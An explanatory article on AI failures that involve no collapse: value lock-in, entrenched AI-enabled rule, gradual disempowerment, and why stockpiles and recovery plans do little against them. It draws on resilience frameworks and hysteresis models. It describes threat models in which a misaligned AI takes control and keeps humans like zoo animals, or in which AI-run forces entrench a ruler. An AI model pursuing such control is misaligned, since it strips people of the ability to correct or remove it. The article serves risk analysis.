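# AI failures with no shock to recover from: lock-in, entrenched rule and gradual loss of human influence

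## What are resilience and recovery, and what would a failure without a shock be?

Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Disaster planners and public health officials have long used the idea. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up more recently, mostly with sudden dangers in mind, such as an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But some of the worst outcomes that people fear from AI involve no breakdown. The power stays on and the shops stay full, while nobody can any longer change the values that govern society, remove the people who rule it, or win back influence that humans have gradually handed to machines.

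Writers in the field do not all use "resilience" and "recovery" in the same way, and whether preparing for disasters helps against AI failures without a shock depends in part on what these words mean.

### Shocks, collapse and recovery

A *shock* is a disruptive event that visibly damages how a society functions, such as a war, a pandemic or a grid failure. A *collapse* is a large and lasting loss of a society's basic functions, such as food supply, public order and industry. Most shocks cause no collapse. Hurricane Sandy, for example, was a shock to New York in 2012 but did not cause a collapse. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights kept running late because road and rail delays stopped airline staff from getting to work.

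Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to set a numerical threshold for how large or lasting the loss has to be. Anyone making the judgment has to name the functions that matter, measure how far they have fallen and specify what would count as restoring them. They also distinguish duration from recoverability. A society could stay broken for centuries and still be able to rebuild, and what it rebuilds need not resemble what it lost.

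The definition of resilience at the head of this section comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the evidence on advanced AI that more than 100 experts helped to guide. The report sorts protective measures by function and illustrates them with examples for cyberattacks. Resistance measures, taken before a shock, make it less likely or less severe. For example, a login can require a second proof of identity, so that a stolen password is not enough. Absorption measures keep critical functions going during the shock, as when operators disconnect infected machines from the network while backup systems carry the load. Recovery measures restore normal function afterwards. For example, an organization that keeps copies of its data offline can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. Adaptation measures leave society less vulnerable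 to the next shock, for instance by encouraging firms to report incidents to a body that can spread the lessons.

This definition is a little loose. In the same report's glossary, resilience covers absorbing, adapting and recovering, but not resistance. Resistance is close to plain prevention, and a term that includes prevention will fit almost any danger. The definition also refers to "harms", which need not be sudden. Bengio and colleagues apply the four functions to job losses from AI, which could build up over years, and suggest monitoring which occupations are at risk, unemployment insurance, reskilling and lifelong learning. Still, they explain each function by what it does before, during or after a shock. They add that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI risks.

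*Recovery capacity* is the part of resilience that restores lost functions after a shock: stockpiles, backups, refuges, spare skills and plans for rebuilding. If recovery capacity is useless against some danger, resistance or adaptation might still help, so it matters which of the three an argument concerns.

### How a catastrophe can leave everybody alive

An *existential catastrophe* is an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, which he defined to include both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development."

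Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use a thought experiment to show what we would miss with a simpler test that counted only extinction as an existential catastrophe. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and everybody dies. Under the extinction test, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord place it at the regime's takeover, which need not have killed anyone, because from then on it was only a matter of time before something finished humanity off.

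Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, builds a classification on the same idea. On this account, losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, and cases differ in which features of the future get locked in. The result could be a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form." The dystopia counts because "potential" refers to what people could still go on to do and become, which they can lose while every one of them is alive and fed. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to improve the long-term future, gives another example, in which a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

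Extinction could also occur without existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if humanity's descendants or other successors carried on a flourishing civilization, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a species would not by itself settle whether humanity's potential had been lost.

A permanent loss of human influence is harder to judge if people still live well. That loss is a catastrophe only if having a say over the world's direction matters a great deal. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that this judgment depends partly on values about which forms of influence and whose interests count. A reader who cares only about health and income will find little to fear in such a world, and evidence about AI would not change that.

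Because it depends on permanence, Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe when humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord note. Calling it one seems odd if people later escape, but refusing to seems worse, since a takeover is exactly the sort of event to avoid. They propose instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. For example, suppose the future has a value of 100 before the takeover and 0 under the regime, with a 5 percent chance of an escape that restores everything. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If the regime later closes off the last way out, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe under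 this definition.

The example also shows that escape is different from rebuilding. People who free themselves from a regime that has kept the farms and factories running do not have to rebuild them. *Reversal* means undoing an entrenched arrangement or regaining lost influence without a collapse coming first. The *point of no return* is the moment after which reversal is no longer realistically possible, whether or not anyone notices it.

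Philosophers have not agreed on a single definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys the candidates, including whether to define it by lost potential or lost expected value, and what kind of probability to use. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and objects that this framing overlooks harm that accumulates. The definition given above fits Kasirzadeh's view because it includes any "event or process." The two views may be closer than they look, since Ord also describes the decisive moment as the point where humanity failed, and a slow decline could have such a point even if nobody could date it.

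### Failures in which society keeps running

*Lock-in* is a state in which some feature of the world is very likely to stay as it is for a very long time. In value lock-in, that feature is a moral or political outlook, which continues to shape laws and choices after people might otherwise have outgrown it. Institutions can be locked in too. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a permanent world government and early decisions about the legal rights of digital beings as possible examples. Lock-in need not be an existential catastrophe. The same paper imagines a world government that would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but would also reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. The loss would outweigh the benefit, but most of humanity's potential would remain.

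*Entrenched AI-enabled rule* is rule by a person or group whom nobody can remove, because AI does the work that rulers used to need other people to do. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. The research organization Forethought warns in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could end this dependence by making it feasible to replace those people with systems loyal to a single person.

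*Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, with no seizure of power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts it with the more familiar scenario of an abrupt AI takeover. In the milder form the paper describes, people keep considerable wealth and lose only their relative influence, while growth and apparent prosperity may mask the change. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, "passive loss of control," for the case in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. Delegation by itself is neither, since people often hand over decisions and keep the means to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for cases in which those means are permanently lost.

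### No collapse and no event

These failures differ from a disaster in more than one respect, and the table sets out the cases that matter most.

| Case | Example | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden event with collapse | A pandemic kills so many people that farms, police forces and factories stop working | Food supply, public order, industry |
| Sudden event without collapse | A small group seizes the government with AI-run forces, and the economy keeps running | The ability to remove their rulers |
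| No event | Over decades AI takes over more and more work and decisions while output grows | Influence over the economy, culture and the state |

"No collapse" means that the basic functions of society survive, and "no event" means that nobody can point to a day on which the change took place. The coup in the table causes no collapse, and it does so little visible damage that it is barely a shock in the sense defined above. But it is an event, with a date and culprits, so its opponents know that something has happened. An alarm, or a plan that waits for a trigger, could therefore work against a coup but not against a slow loss of influence. Value lock-in can be sudden or gradual. A world government might write its principles into a charter that nobody can amend, or opinion might narrow over a century until nobody holds a rival outlook.

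A slow process can also end in collapse. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis describes a build-up of smaller AI-driven disruptions that weakens institutions, markets and trust until a modest further disturbance sets off cascading failures and an irreversible collapse. Although the build-up is gradual, this case belongs in the first row of the table because it has a triggering event and leaves ruins. The phrase "gradual AI risk" can therefore refer either to this kind of collapse or to a failure without a shock.

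Some cases don't fit neatly into one row of the table. Kulveit and colleagues describe an "absolute" form of disempowerment in which AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, so that people struggle to meet basic needs even though total economic output remains high. People's access to food has collapsed in this case, but no single event caused it. The third row refers to the milder form, in which living standards hold up.

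The arithmetic of risk has a place for failures without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of an existential outcome into two parts, which in slightly simplified notation are:

P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

Here C is a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once C has happened, whether by preserving what matters or by restoring it. If P(C) were 10 percent and Q were 80 percent, the first part, the chance that C happens and an existential outcome follows, would be 2 percent. These figures are illustrative, since Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither quantity. They insist that anyone who leaves out the last term, the chance of an existential outcome without C, must assume it is zero. They intend that term to cover gradual disempowerment. A coup that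 leaves the economy running seems to belong there too, unless one counts the takeover itself as the catastrophe.

Stockpiles, refuges and plans for rebuilding are attempts to raise Q, which appears only in the first part of the sum. That leaves open what recovery capacity could do when a coup has destroyed nothing (the second row of the table) or a decline has no specific date (the third row).

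## Why would recovery capacity have nothing to act on?

Stockpiles, backups, refuges, spare skills and plans for rebuilding are all useful when something has broken. The argument that they are no use against a failure without a shock has three premises:

1. Recovery capacity works by restoring functions that a society has lost.
2. It can do this only if a trigger tells people to start, if there is a lost function to restore, and if some people outside the new order are free to rebuild.
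3. When values lock in, rulers entrench themselves or human influence drains away while living standards hold up, at least one of these conditions fails.

It follows that recovery capacity cannot undo such a failure, however much of it a society has.

This argument is an inference from how several frameworks describe resilience, and none of them states it in full. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes closest. It holds that no recovery plan applies where regaining control over AI is impossible, so "resilience" can only mean preventing such cases. But Gruetzemacher counts gradual disempowerment among the cases where regaining control is extremely costly rather than impossible, and so might not accept the argument there.

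Part of the argument is true by definition, since a failure without a collapse leaves society's basic functions intact. That doesn't establish whether AI will produce such failures. Some slow processes would end in collapse, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and people whom AI systems had outbid for land and energy would benefit from a food stockpile. We can check the frameworks themselves to see whether recovery depends on lost functions and whether a broader idea of resilience avoids the problem.

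### The resilience curve

In disaster engineering the link between recovery and lost functions is explicit. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a community withstands earthquakes, based on what engineers now call the resilience curve. The curve plots the performance of some system over time, such as the share of normal electricity supply that reaches customers. It runs level at 100, drops when the earthquake hits and climbs back as crews make repairs. The loss is the area between normal and actual performance:

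loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here Q(t) is performance at time t as a percentage of normal, t₀ is when the shock hits, and t₁ is when performance returns to normal.

Suppose output falls from 100 to 60 and recovers in a straight line over 10 months. The lost output forms a triangle 40 points high and 10 months long, with an area of ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 point-months. Preparation could halve this loss to 100 point-months, either with backup generators that limit the drop to 20 points or with spare parts that allow crews to finish the repairs in 5 months.

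If nobody can remove the rulers of a prosperous society but its output stays at 100, the gap is zero in every month and so is the loss. If the economy grows after the takeover, the formula gives a negative loss, which is a gain. In both cases, generators and spare parts have no triangle to shrink.

An engineer could fairly object that the curve can plot anything, including people's influence over their government, if someone finds a way to measure it. Suppose influence starts at 100, falls by 1 point a year for 50 years and then stays at 50. After a century the cumulative loss is 3,750 point-years, and it grows by another 50 every year. So the curve can show the failure if someone has chosen the right quantity to plot.

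"Normal" also has to stay fixed. If statisticians reset it each year to the average of the previous ten years, the gap in this example never gets much above 5 points, and it disappears within about ten years of the end of the decline, even though people have only half the influence they started with. Even a well-chosen curve only measures the loss, and measuring it is no reason to think that generators or grain would bring influence back.

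### Three layers of defence against extinction

The best-known use of "resilience" in work on existential risk is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all. Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe grows to a global scale. Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. A danger has to get through all three layers to kill everybody, so the probability of extinction from it is

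p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If c is 20 percent, g is 50 percent and e is 10 percent, p is 1 percent.

Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves p. Cutting c from 20 to 10 percent lowers p as much as cutting e from 10 to 5 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to look for the factor they can halve the most times. A factor close to 100 percent is usually a bad choice. If a large asteroid strikes, for example, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so it makes more sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food than on containing the damage. With a large enough budget, diminishing returns make it worth strengthening all three layers.

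The resilience layer depends on survivors. People live all over the planet, and some are isolated for months at a time or have several years' worth of stored food, so a few might survive even a terrible catastrophe and rebuild. This is a defence against extinction, the only outcome the article addresses. The article notes that other outcomes could also permanently curtail humanity's potential, but puts a classification of those risks "beyond the scope of this article." Applying its advice to existential risk in general therefore stretches it beyond its intended scope.

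Suppose, as an invented example, that total existential risk is 10 percentage points, of which 4 come from failures that involve a collapse and 6 from failures that do not. Halving e reduces the 4 points to 2 and leaves a total of 8. Halving it again removes only one more point, and even perfect refuges and food stores would leave 6. Halving the chance that failures without a collapse begin would reduce the 6 points to 3 and leave a total of 7.

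In this example, the first halving of e saves 2 points and halving the other risk saves 3, so working on e is better value only if it costs less than two-thirds as much as working on the other risk. If 9 points of risk ran through collapse and only 1 did not, recovery would look far more attractive. The real split is unknown, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deliberately leave open how to divide money between different risks.

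The model's formula would still work for a takeover if e stood for the chance that the takeover becomes permanent. But if AI does make rulers impossible to remove, e is close to 100 percent, and under the halving rule the money is then better spent on another layer.

One category in the article, "capability risk", comes close to lock-in. A capability risk permanently removes an important ability of society, which leads to extinction, perhaps after hundreds or thousands of years. The article's example is a move to "a social structure which precluded the ability to adapt to new circumstances." The surveillance regime in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's thought experiment would fit this description. But a capability risk counts only because extinction follows, so a regime that kept its subjects alive forever would not qualify.

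The article's suggestions for strengthening the resilience layer include disaster shelters, permanently staffed underground refuges and settlements on other planets. None of these would restore a rigid society's ability to adapt, although an isolated settlement might preserve a different way of life.

### What recovery would need

A recovery plan needs a trigger, a moment at which somebody puts it into effect. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that gradual loss of control does not come down to "a single defining event." Without such an event, it is also harder to organize a response. People cooperate against a harm once they recognize it, but as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, a threat that doesn't look like one can grow considerably before then. The delay could make the damage harder to reverse because of hysteresis,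 in which restoring the old conditions fails to restore the old state.

Gradual loss of control is hard to describe without a trigger. Chin defines it as a build-up of smaller disruptions until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe." The paper's historical precedent, the Flash Crash of May 2010, was a shock followed by a recovery. US stock indices plunged, wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value, and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. But the pathway Chin maps for AI, in which machines displace workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive, has no obvious date on which the catastrophe begins.

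A coup does have a date. Its opponents know when to act, so in their case the difficulty lies elsewhere.

After a pandemic, planners know roughly what they want to restore, such as working hospitals and full harvests. A coup that keeps the economy running leaves these intact, but people lose the ability to remove their rulers. That ability could also count as a function of society, and citizens could prepare to restore it, for instance by planning for a government in exile. This is a reasonable amendment to the argument, but such a plan needs people with enough power to carry it out, and stockpiled supplies do not give them that power.

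Almost everybody wants a bridge rebuilt after a flood, but many people may not want to reverse a slow loss of human influence. If they handed decisions to AI because it decided better or more cheaply, going back to the old arrangement would mean accepting worse or more expensive decisions.

Recovery needs people who are free to rebuild. Survivors who leave a shelter after a nuclear war could farm whatever land was still usable, with no government to stop them, but after a global takeover they would meet a working state with its own police and machines. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that a deliberate enemy of humanity could anticipate plans for survival and respond to them. They mean an enemy trying to reach everyone, probably to kill them, but a ruler who wanted no rivals could look for the refuges too.

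This condition doesn't fail in every case. If a group seizes a single country, exiles and foreign governments remain outside its control, though they may be too weak to help. The condition fails completely only when the new order covers the world or nobody outside can challenge it. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone forbidding people to live and work without AI, but those who try may be unable to compete.

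### Does a broader definition of resilience help?

The best reply is that the argument defines resilience too narrowly. On a broader view, a resilient society adapts and, when necessary, transforms itself. It would notice that people were losing influence and change its institutions without waiting for a breakdown.

This view has a basis in research on disasters and development. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) reviews work that divides resilience into several capacities. Coping capacity lets a society get through a disruption and recover soon afterwards. Adaptive capacity lets it prepare for later challenges and change as they come. Transformative capacity lets it put the whole system on a new and better path, which can involve fundamental changes to institutions. A society with enough transformative capacity could presumably abolish a locked-in institution.

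These capacities can conflict. Gandhi and colleagues note that coping means preserving a system's structure and identity, while adapting or transforming can mean giving them up. If the system is an entrenched regime, its ability to cope makes it harder to remove, and preparing for shocks might even strengthen it.

Researchers tend to narrow the broad definition when they apply it. Gandhi and colleagues propose indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI risks and how well it could cope and adapt. They fold transformative capacity into adaptive capacity, and they work out the indicators only for cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, with Australia as a trial case. Their examples of transformative capacity include AI systems that predict cyberthreats and monitor for biological hazards. Those would improve defences against shocks rather than change who holds power. However, Gandhi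 and colleagues say the framework should cover more risks. They also count measures that make harm less likely as part of adaptive capacity, so the definition already includes prevention.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the reply its best support in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread, and resilience as the capacity to adapt. Society can make a harmful use of AI less likely (avoidance), limit the initial harm if that use occurs (defence), or limit the damage that follows (remedy). One of their three worked examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, so they clearly mean the framework to cover more than sudden disasters.

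Of the three kinds of intervention, only remedy resembles recovery. For elections in which AI-generated media have misled voters, Bernardi and colleagues suggest an investigation and, in extreme cases, a rerun. A rerun can undo serious political harm even when there is no physical or economic damage to repair. But it works only while a court or an election commission has the authority to order it and those in power obey. In the terms used here, it is a reversal, which has to come before the point of no return.

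In another example from Bernardi and colleagues, workers who lose their jobs to AI could receive compensation greater than their old wages, which would leave them "(at least financially) better off." Their income would have more than recovered, but the money would not replace the ability to bargain or strike that they had when employers needed them.

### The AI Safety Report's resilience chapter

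The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a fair test of the broad view because its definition, which covers "shocks and harms," seems to leave room for slow problems. Bengio and colleagues discuss how AI could strengthen democratic institutions, for example by making government more transparent and helping citizens coordinate. They also warn that tools for analysing vast streams of data could be used for surveillance and social control. This discussion could be a starting point for extending the chapter to entrenched rule.

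Still, the framework centres on a shock. Even adaptation, the function the broad view relies on most, is meant to reduce vulnerability to "future shocks." A diagram in the chapter arranges all four functions around a shock.

The chapter's main table of measures has a row for biological and chemical attacks, one for cyberattacks, one for synthetic media, crime and manipulation, and one for measures that apply across many risks. It has no row for loss of autonomy, although the report has a section on risks to human autonomy, which its glossary defines as people's effective capacity to form and act on their own beliefs, values and goals. The recovery column lists stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, offline backups, notices that correct synthetic content, and protocols for restoring functions after emergencies.

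The row of general measures includes keeping a "human in the loop," meaning that people review and approve what an AI system does. The stated aim is to keep critical functions going when AI systems fail, rather than to protect human influence. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because the systems work well enough that people are no longer needed.

The table gives examples, so a missing row does not prove that Bengio and colleagues think resilience is irrelevant to autonomy. But without that row, a government looking for measures against a slow loss of influence would have to work them out itself.

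The chapter comes closest to such a case in its discussion of labour markets. The recovery measures there are reskilling and redevelopment programmes, which could work well if AI eliminates some jobs but creates others that displaced workers can take. But reskilling can't restore people's economic influence if AI can also do the jobs for which they retrain. Unemployment insurance, which the chapter lists under absorption, would help them pay the rent but wouldn't make anyone need their work. Monitoring which occupations are at risk might give a society time to act before workers lose their bargaining power, but it is a resistance measure rather than a recovery measure.

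### Two other approaches from 2026

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, treats resilience mainly as a way to keep the costs of accidents down. Jackson expects a future of "normal AI accidents," a phrase adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly connected systems. Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, without denying that they could happen, and asks which countries would gain the most from AI after subtracting the costs of its accidents and disruption. In one illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5 percent lower costs eventually overtakes it.

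By this accounting, a rich and orderly society in which people had lost their say would do very well, because its benefits would be large and its incidents few. Its loss on the resilience curve would likewise be zero. The scenarios also leave out how benefits and costs are distributed within a country. Jackson recommends programmes for displaced workers, but mainly because displacement could lead to unrest or violence. If people lost their economic influence and stayed calm, that loss would hardly count as a cost.

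One recommendation could still help against gradual disempowerment. Jackson wants the operators of power grids and other infrastructure to keep the ability to run them without AI, so that they can restore services after an AI failure, even though this costs money and the fallback may be less efficient. People would need the same skills if they wanted to take decisions back from an AI system that was working well. These skills are part of recovery capacity, so it would be going too far to claim that no part of recovery capacity could help.

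The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda written by AI scientists from several countries, has moved towards the broad view. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) already noted that disruptions from AI might come as a cascade of harms rather than as distinct events. It proposed preparing for many kinds of threat, above all by strengthening economic, biological and information security infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes societal resilience a main branch of AI safety research. It also names gradual disempowerment, which could come about through economic competition from AI and cultural displacement.

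That seems to be just what the broad view calls for. But gradual disempowerment does not appear among the goals for incident response, which include helping institutions recover from disruptions. It comes up in a separate discussion of institutions for AI agents (systems that act with some independence). Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues propose new market rules, systems for tracking agents' reputations, and bodies to give guidance on acceptable AI behaviour. These would have to be working before people had lost much influence. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

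### Recovery, prevention or reversal?

Defining resilience to include adaptation and transformation does not make recovery useful against lock-in or a slow loss of influence. Most of the measures proposed for these failures aim to prevent them, so "prevention" is a plainer word for these measures than "resilience".

The broad view is right that a society can sometimes act after it has lost something and before the loss is permanent, as when a court orders a new election or engineers switch a grid back to manual control. Reversing the loss depends on people who still have the authority to make the change and the skills to carry it out. Spare skills could help with that, but vaccines, grain and underground shelters do little to help. After the point of no return, no measure can realistically reverse the loss.

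The definition of resilience also affects how people read budgets. According to Bengio and colleagues, the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience. The word "resilience" alone doesn't make clear whether the money would pay for vaccine stockpiles, better cyberdefences or ways of keeping humans in charge of important decisions.

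## How can a slow change become irreversible with no event to mark it?

Some systems drift past a threshold without anyone noticing, and then fail to return when conditions improve. Ecologists have studied such systems since the 1970s, and their ideas are a natural starting point for asking whether a slow loss of human influence could become permanent. If it could, people who hand decisions to AI a little at a time, expecting to take them back the same way, might pass a point of no return without an event such as a coup or the adoption of a charter that nobody can amend.

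### Two kinds of resilience

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguished an ecological system's "stability", its ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, from its "resilience", its ability to absorb change and persist. *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) renamed the first "engineering resilience" and the second "ecological resilience". Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists a disturbance and how fast it returns to equilibrium. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can absorb before different processes take control of it.

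A ball in a valley illustrates the difference. If the walls are steep, the ball rolls back quickly after a nudge, which is engineering resilience. But if the ridge is low, a modest push sends the ball into the next valley, where it stays. The two valleys are *alternative stable states*, conditions the same system can settle into under the same circumstances. The resilience curve from disaster engineering would stay level while the ridge slowly got lower.

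Holling describes how this happened in grasslands in east and south Africa. Wild herds grazed in intense bursts, which kept deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses in balance with more productive ones. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses took over and the land yielded more in the short term, but it lost its protection against drought. A dry spell that the old grassland would have survived could turn it into shrubland, and changes in the soil and the flow of water could make the shift "essentially irreversible."

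Output rose in this case while resilience fell, which is the pattern people fear from AI. The ending differed from the feared AI outcome because drought is a shock and ranchers could see the shrubs. The ecological cases support the idea that good results can hide growing fragility, but they usually end in a visible breakdown.

### Bad states can be resilient too

Under both of Holling's definitions, a bad state can be resilient. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, observe that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient. Dornelles, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a bridging concept for undesirable resilience in social-ecological systems*, use "undesirable resilience" for the persistence of outcomes that harm society, such as concentration of power. They add that resilience can be desirable for some people and undesirable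 for others.

In a polluted lake, the pollution helps to sustain itself. Carpenter and colleagues explain that when the water contains little phosphorus, it keeps enough oxygen for iron in the sediment to hold the phosphorus there. When too much phosphorus washes in from farms, algae multiply, die and sink, and their decay uses up the oxygen. The sediment then releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae. If enough phosphorus has built up in the sediment, the lake turns murky even when the water starts out clean, and only reducing the phosphorus in the sediment can make the lake clear again.

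Political feedback can work similarly. Dornelles and colleagues cite the Australian coal industry, which had an interest in keeping the country dependent on coal. The industry influenced unions and governments, and this made climate policies ineffective.

Feedback that holds a system in place can be useful. Scheffer and Westley (2007) argue in *The Evolutionary Basis of Rigidity* that the tendency to lock into one pattern usually serves some purpose, such as filtering out noise in a cell, but makes the system less able to adjust. This can go as far as a rigidity trap, in which strong controls reinforce themselves until the system is too inflexible to adapt. In the formal model that Carpenter and Brock (2008) present in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps*, too much control raises the risk of catastrophic breakdown. A rigid regime might therefore collapse rather than last forever, so a trap by itself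 is weaker than lock-in.

### A model with one equation

A standard equation shows how a slow change can remove a good state altogether:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Suppose x is people's influence over their institutions, with positive values good and negative values bad. Suppose also that r is how strongly outside conditions favour human influence, for instance because employers need workers. The left-hand side is the speed at which x changes. The term x makes influence reinforce itself, and −x³ stops it from growing or shrinking without limit.

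When r is 0, x can rest at 1 or at −1. It can also balance at 0, but the slightest nudge sends it toward one of those two values. The table shows what happens to the good state as r slowly falls. The last column gives the time a small disturbance takes to shrink by 63 percent.

| r | Resting level of x | Smallest sudden drop in x that tips it | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
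| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| −0.39 | No good state | None needed | None |

The resting points satisfy r = x³ − x. For positive x, the right-hand side has a minimum of about −0.385 at x ≈ 0.577, where 3x² = 1. Once r falls below this minimum, the good state no longer exists, and x slides to about −1.16 without any push. The last step in r, from −0.38 to −0.39, is no bigger than the steps before it.

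Restoring r to 0 does not undo this, because at r = 0 a system that starts near −1.16 settles at −1. Raising r to 0.30 lifts x only to −0.79. x returns to the good side only when r exceeds about +0.385, where the bad state disappears. Between −0.385 and +0.385, the system's state depends on its history, a property called *hysteresis*. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #5 Social-ecological traps* (2016) draws a similar practical lesson, that piecemeal change is not enough to escape such traps.

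Fishing in the Great Lakes may be a real case. Holling describes long periods of high catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish, each followed by a sudden fall in numbers. Fishing then eased, but none of these populations showed signs of returning to its old level. Sturgeon grow slowly and mature late, which might explain their failure to recover without hysteresis.

The good state can still be recovered for a while after r crosses the threshold in the equation. If r falls from −0.38 to −0.39 and stays there, x takes about 25 time units to fall from 0.63 to 0. Restoring r to 0 within that time saves the good state, because x is still on the right side of the ridge. After that, r has to rise above +0.385. The point of no return therefore comes well after the threshold, and nothing dramatic has to happen at either point.

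There may be some warning, because recovery from small disturbances slows down near the threshold, as the table shows. *Community Resilience to Climate Change* describes recovery times and the size of fluctuations as possible clues to where an ecological threshold lies. But influence over institutions is much harder to measure than phosphorus in a lake.

### Human skill and delegation to AI

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) applies this kind of mathematics to AI. Its model tracks human capability, H, and delegation, D, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Both range from 0 to 1.

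dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people learn by doing the tasks they keep, and they learn faster when they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows a little learning from scratch.

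In the second equation, delegation spreads when AI is more capable than people and through social pressure, which depends on D̄, the average level of delegation in the population. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

K is AI's capability relative to that of human experts, with 1 meaning parity. Park and colleagues estimate it by dividing AI scores by expert scores on four tests (general knowledge, coding, medicine and law), capping each ratio at 1 and averaging the results. GPT-3.5 scores 0.57, GPT-4 scores 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scores 0.96. Park and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, since tests can overstate competence in real work.

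The model has two stable states when K is below 1. In the autonomous state (H = 1, D = 0), people have full capability and delegate nothing. In the dependent state (H = 0, D = 1), they have no capability and delegate everything. A third point, with no capability and no delegation, is unstable and is a fixed point only if ε is zero. Another unstable fixed point lies between the two stable states, on the boundary that separates them.

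Small departures from the dependent state die away. If a few people pick up a skill, they soon forget it for lack of practice. If they take back a few tasks, they do them worse than the AI and feel pressure to delegate like everyone else. The two eigenvalues at this state, which give the rates at which small departures grow or shrink, are −β and −(γK + δ), and both are always negative. At the autonomous state, one of the eigenvalues is γ(K − 1), which turns positive when K exceeds 1, so even a little delegation then tends to grow.

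Better AI also moves the ridge closer to the autonomous state before K reaches 1. In an invented case where α equals β, γ equals δ, and ε is small enough to ignore, the balance point on the ridge is at 22 percent delegation when K is 0.5, 5 percent when K is 0.9, and 0.5 percent when K is 0.99. The autonomous state has full human capability in all three cases, so a test of people's skills would show no change even as the state's ecological resilience almost disappeared.

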